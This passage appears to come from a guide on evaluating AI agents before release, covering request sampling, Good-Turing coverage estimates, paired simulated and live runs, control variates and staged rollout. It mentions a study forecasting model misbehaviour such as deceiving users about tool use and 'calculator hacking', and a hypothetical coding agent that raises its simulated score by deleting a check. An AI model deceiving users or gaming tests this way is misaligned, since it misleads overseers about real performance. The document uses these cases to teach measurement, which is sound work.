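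In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as deceiving a user about its use of tools. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real results, then graded real conversations after the launch with the same instructions. The forecasts were not made entirely in advance, because they included a change made to the method after the launch.

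The team left out Enterprise accounts, conversations with attachments, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts may therefore not hold for, say, an accountant who uploads spreadsheets.

### Sampling and weighting real use

The developer next draws a random sample of recent requests, rather than using requests that led to complaints, which are easier to find but unusual. If the claim were about customers rather than requests, the developer would draw companies first and then one request from each, so that a few very large companies did not dominate the sample.

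Williams and colleagues took a uniform sample of real conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. For misbehaviours whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, in cases where the two methods could be compared. But assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the replay, which did better for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed.

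Recorded requests also depend partly on the old version's replies, because a user and a model produce the prompts together (*When Both Sides Adapt*, 2026). A new product has no recordings, so its developer could sample the requests that people now send to a help desk, or use public data. Outside evaluators usually have to use public data because, as OpenAI notes, laboratories can't normally share private conversations. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from the public WildChat collection were weaker but still informative.

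The developer then sorts the sampled requests into types and writes scenarios for each. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of real requests, the tool satisfies a fraction sᵢ of them, and a failure does harm hᵢ, then

expected satisfaction = Σ wᵢsᵢ
expected harm per request = Σ wᵢhᵢ(1 − sᵢ)

| Type of request | Share of real requests | Satisfied in simulation | Harm of one failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
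| An employee resigns | 80% | 99% | 1 | 0.008 |
| A contract ends | 15% | 90% | 1 | 0.015 |
| The company dismisses someone for misconduct | 5% | 70% | 20 | 0.300 |

With equal numbers of scenarios for each type, average satisfaction would be 86%. Weighting by real use raises it to 96%, but dismissals account for 93% of the expected harm, so the developer needs both figures. The shares of real use come from the sample. The factor of 20 is a judgement about how much worse it is if an angry former employee gets in, and customers may want a say in it.

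A scenario can also lose what mattered in the original session. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual measures of a user simulator would detect this kind of loss. They degraded simulated users in ten ways, for example by changing the user's goal, removing requirements, or telling the simulated user to accept broken work. Three existing sets of measures detected only five or six of the ten, and the combined scores from these measures even favoured the simulated users who accepted broken work.

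The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team designed them after seeing these gaps, so faults it had not planned for would be a harder test. A developer can still use the method by spoiling some scenarios on purpose and checking that the simulator's quality score drops.

### Two estimates of coverage

Suppose the developer draws 1,000 scenarios independently from real use and the tool passes them all. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of passing all 1,000 would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. At p = 0.3% this is about 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenarios.

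The 0.3% limit applies only to the world in which the tool ran, so if it ran on twins, the limit covers its failure rate on twins, as scored by the judge used in those runs. The limit also assumes that nobody fixed the tool in response to failures in the same 1,000 scenarios, since that would be adaptive reuse.

The other estimate answers a different question, namely how much of real use the sample has missed. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed the approach at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Suppose the developer sorts 1,000 live sessions into types, and 40 of them are the only session of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of future sessions that will be of an unseen type is

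(types seen exactly once) ÷ (sessions) = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

To see why, compare one session with the other 999. Its type is absent from the others if it occurs only once in the whole sample, which is true of 40 of the 1,000 sessions. A fresh session should therefore be of a new type about 4% of the time. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62 divided by the number of sessions. With 1,000 sessions, that is a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points, so the 4% is rough.

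The answer also depends on what counts as a type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the estimate to types that appear only a few times in a sample. The paper applies it to wristbands and other wearable sensors that recognise what a person is doing. Sorting one set of recordings by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78 and increased the share of use that the data covered thinly. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into types with fewer than five examples, and the figure was the same for hospital admissions.

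Pal and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the method is general. But dividing sessions finely enough always gives a high figure, because each session eventually becomes its own type. The developer of the access tool should separate requests only by differences that might affect success, such as the number of accounts, and ignore the employee's name. The samples also need to be independent, but one of the data sets consists of overlapping five-second recordings of two people, so recordings of a third person would probably contain more unfamiliar types than estimated.

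Both calculations treat the scenarios as random draws from the population being measured, so they don't measure coverage of real use if people or models invented the scenarios. When a language model writes 1,000 scenarios, the population is everything the model might write in response to the same prompt. *NOVA* (2026) accordingly describes the Good-Turing figure as the chance that another sample from the current generator will be new.

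Suppose that 6% of real requests concern employees of a subsidiary with its own identity service, and the tool fails on all of them. If the model never generates a scenario about a subsidiary, the tool can pass all 1,000 invented scenarios and still fail on 6% of real requests. The Good-Turing estimate may be close to zero, because the model has started to repeat scenario types. If a person instead writes 50 deliberately different scenarios, every type occurs once, so the estimate is 100%, however well the 50 cover real use.

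### Changing only the environment

The sampled requests can also serve to check the twin, in the way ClawsBench compared recorded requests and responses. Because they are sampled, differences turn up in proportion to how often customers would meet them.

Williams and colleagues also measured how much an unfaithful test environment contributed to their errors. They had GPT-5.4 regenerate its replies in real conversations with users. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in misbehaviour came from the test environment. They then kept the environment fixed and switched to conversations with the older GPT-5.2, which isolated the effect of different prompts.

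The environment caused most of the largest errors. The forecast for a form of cheating the team calls calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The two sources of error sometimes partly cancelled each other out, so an accurate forecast didn't prove that either was small.

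For a team in this position, more faithful tools would improve the forecasts more than a better mix of conversations would. The study could not detect grading errors. The same model graded the forecasts and the real conversations, so any misbehaviour it overlooked was missing from both.

### Correcting a simulated score with paired runs

In a paired run, the tool handles the same request in both worlds. The developer picks 100 of the sampled requests at random, before seeing any results. In the live run, an engineer checks what the former employee can still open and closes it at once if the tool has failed. The developer also reconstructs the request on the twin, where the usual judge gives a verdict. The results are:

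| | Satisfied live | Not satisfied live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied in simulation | 82 | 13 | 95 |
| Not satisfied in simulation | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

In a separate random sample of 2,000 requests that the developer ran only in simulation, the tool satisfied 96%. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few real outcomes. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted it to simulated and real trials of robots. In its simplest form,

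corrected estimate = simulated average + average of (live result − simulated result) over the pairs
= 96% + (84% − 95%) = 85%

To find the margin of error, count 1 for a satisfied run and 0 for any other. The difference between live and simulated results is then −1 in 13 pairs, +1 in 2 and 0 in the remaining 85. Its average is −0.11 and its variance is 0.15 − 0.11², or about 0.138. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore

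√(0.138/100 + 0.96 × 0.04/2,000) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

which gives a 95% margin of about 7.3 points. The 100 live runs on their own give an estimate of 84% with a margin of 7.2 points, so the 2,000 simulated runs have not improved the precision at all. The verdicts correlate only weakly, at about 0.28. The simulation passes almost everything and flagged only 3 of the 16 requests that failed live.

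The pairs were still worth running because they show that the simulated score is 11 points too high, give or take 7. The corrected estimate is between about 78% and 92%, so the claim of at least 90% is probably false, although this sample doesn't rule it out. The developer can also read the 13 cases that passed only in simulation.

Suppose most of the 13 involve the identity service's delay, and the developer adds that delay to the twin without changing the tool. Because the old pairs guided this repair, the developer needs new pairs to check its effect. In 100 new pairs, the tool satisfies 86 requests in simulation and 84 live, including 5 that pass only in simulation and 3 that pass only live. If the tool now satisfies 87% of 2,000 new simulated runs, the corrected estimate is again 85%, but with a margin of 5.7 points. Reaching the same margin with live runs alone would take about 160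 of them.

### When simulation saves real trials

The simple correction gives the simulation full weight even if it predicts poorly. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related method called control variates, which gives the simulation less weight when its results correlate weakly with real ones. With n pairs, k further simulated runs and a correlation of ρ, the best weight multiplies the variance of the live average by

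1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

The table shows what this means for 100 pairs and 2,000 further simulated runs.

| Correlation between paired results | Live runs that would give the same precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.28 | 108 |
| 0.5 | 131 |
| 0.7 | 188 |
| 0.9 | 438 |

In the original example, the better weighting reduces the margin from 7.3 points to 6.9. Adding more simulated runs would barely help, because k/(k + n) is already close to 1.

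Luo and colleagues tested the method on self-driving cars, measuring the car's closest distance to another vehicle. They used 138 real drives through intersections, a simulated reconstruction of each, and 781 further simulated drives. The correlation between the real and reconstructed distances was 0.995, and the method's estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. This is close to the best possible case, since the simulator rebuilt logged drives that used the same driving policy, and nobody can reconstruct a conversation with a customer that closely.

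A trial with a four-legged robot went less well. The researchers measured the robot's errors in following speed commands, and the simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding 400 simulated runs to 200 pairs of simulated and real runs gave almost no benefit. They then used 40 or 50 of the pairs to train a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. Training on 50 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62. They report that matching the improvement without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. But the variances they give imply only about 6% more, because the pairs used to train the model could not also count towards the estimate.

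Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picked up objects, most of them toy kitchen items. With 60 pairs of simulated and real trials and a correlation of 0.72 between their results, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%. For a second control program, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When the researchers left out one difficult starting position, the second program's correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The simulated results distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but did not predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy positions.

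Their method guarantees a valid margin of error only if the extra simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones. In practice, they took the extra objects from collections of computer models and treated about 120 real objects as the population of interest. Software teams can meet this condition more easily because they can draw both samples from the same log of requests.

The team also ran 20 slightly different simulated starting positions for each real one and averaged the results. A developer could similarly run each paired request 20 times on the twin and use the fraction of runs that succeed, which should usually predict the live result better than the result of a single run.

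Others have since taken up the same idea. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the paired correction to robots that do fine manipulation. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) moves from testing to training, and studies how to combine plentiful data from a biased simulator with real experience to improve the agent's real performance. This would bring the correction into the training of an agent that would otherwise learn only in a simulated test world, but the agent would have to keep collecting real experience.

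### Shadow running, limited release and live trials

A paired sample with an engineer present for every run is still artificial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends moving from simulation to deployment in stages, with full release only after the team has tested its monitoring and rollback procedure. The table compares three ways of using live requests before full release.

| | Shadow running | Limited release | Randomised live trial |
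|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The old version acts, and the new one records what it would have done | A small share of users gets the new version | Chance decides who gets which version |
| What it can detect | Unfamiliar requests, crashes, and decisions that differ from the old version's | Frequent failures with real users and live services | Whether the new version causes better or worse outcomes |
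| What it misses | The effects of the new version's actions, and users' replies to it | Rare failures, and small changes in quality | Rare failures, and harm that appears after the trial |
| Main cost | Running two versions and judging their disagreements | Close monitoring and a tested way back | Enough users in each group, often hundreds or thousands |
| Risk to users | Very low if the new version really cannot act | Confined to the chosen share | Everyone in the new version's group |

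Shadow running can reveal a fault only if the developer records the data that would show it. Suppose the new version would post "Access removed" two seconds after asking the identity service to disable an account. The old version sends the same request, and the service disables the account eight minutes later. The developer can see that the message would have come too early if the log includes the time the account was disabled, but not if it includes only the actions the two versions chose.

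For a limited release, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending 5–10% of traffic to the new version, monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back immediately if results get worse. The right monitoring period depends on traffic. If customers send 200 removal requests a day, 10% of them over two days is only 40. No failures among 40 requests would put the failure rate below about 7%, which is little reassurance for a security tool. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) adds automatic rollback, which limits how many people a bad version reaches but can't recover files that a former employee has already downloaded.

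Results from a limited release may also be misleading if the first customers are volunteers, who are often more skilled or more patient than other customers. Random assignment removes that problem but requires more users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 84% to 89%, the developer needs about 730 independent requests in each group. Assigning whole companies at random would be wise, because a security team that used both versions might carry its checking habits from one to the other. This would require a larger trial, since requests from the same company tend to be similar.

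Running both versions with simulated users does not replace a randomised trial. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that such an experiment is an observational study. A language model fills in details about the person it simulates, such as income, education or region. These details can differ between the two versions, so they may cause part of the difference in results.

Teams can still use simulation to choose which versions get a live trial. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this for a customer-support agent. Simulated customers talk to each candidate, and a program generates the replies from the bank's systems. A candidate becomes eligible for a live trial if its results, compared with the current agent's, meet a criterion set in advance. In one round, the team screened open models in more than 16,000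 simulated conversations. In the live trial, the chosen model raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person by 8.82 percentage points, and customer satisfaction did not change significantly.

This is good evidence that an imperfect simulation can help a company find a better agent, because the outcome came from real customers. But a live trial of the winner can't show how many good candidates the simulation screened out. In an earlier trial, the bank's satisfaction score rose by 36.69 points on a scale from −100 to 100. That result is harder to interpret because the new agent also handled a wider range of requests than the old one.

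Alcobaça and colleagues also report a high correlation between simulated and real scores, but over only four versions. With so few, even a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to almost 1. They acknowledge that the simulation does not test the bank's systems, so a delay like the identity service's would appear only in the live trial.

### Rare and severe failures

Suppose that one request in 1,000 lets a dismissed employee copy a company's customer records. A sample of 100 pairs has less than a 10% chance of including such a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent live requests without a failure. Thirty thousand simulated runs are feasible, but they reveal only failures that the twin can reproduce. The correction methods don't solve this either, because they estimate averages. Luo and colleagues say their approach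 may not capture safety-critical concerns for this reason.

Large companies can detect rarer problems. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. By the zero-failure bound, ruling out a problem at that rate takes about 100,000 conversations with no failures. ChatGPT gets that many conversations in a short time, but most products do not.

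A smaller developer can focus its live runs on requests where failures would do the most harm. Dismissals make up 5% of requests, so a random sample of 100 contains about five. If none of the five fails, the failure rate for dismissals could still be as high as 45%. If the developer instead makes half the sample dismissals and none of those 50 fails, the upper limit drops to about 6%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, similarly recommends targeted real-world checks for uncertain cases. To estimate overall satisfaction from such a sample, the developer has to weight dismissals at their true share of 5%. That requires knowing how likely each request was to enter the sample, so the developer can't pick cases by hand.

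The developer can also start from the harm and work backwards to its possible causes. A dismissed employee might be able to copy the records if the identity service stalls or an administrator restores the account by mistake. An engineer can create these conditions on a live test account and see what the tool does. This test can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. If the tool fails or nobody can create the conditions safely, the company can keep requiring a person to approve dismissals and let the tool handle resignations by itself.

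### When to repeat the test

The correction of −11 points applies only to one version of the tool, one twin and one judge. Suppose a coding agent keeps optimising the tool for its simulated score until it reaches 98%. Subtracting 11 points would give 87%, but if the agent gained the extra points by deleting a check that never matters on the twin, real satisfaction may have fallen to 70%. The correction becomes less reliable each time a developer selects a version by its simulated score, and the developer needs new pairs to measure by how much. New pairs are also needed when the model in the user simulator or the judge changes, even if the tool stays the same.

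Changes in the services are easier to detect. The developer can send the same recorded requests to a live test account every night and compare the responses with the twin's. This will catch new error codes and missing fields, as well as longer delays if the test measures response time.

If the Good-Turing estimate is right, about 40 of the next 1,000 sessions should be of a type missing from the original sample. If 80 are, either customers have begun to use the tool differently or the original sample was not representative, and the weights need revising in both cases.

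Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed between that model and the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation. The team had drawn its conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but later thought the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.
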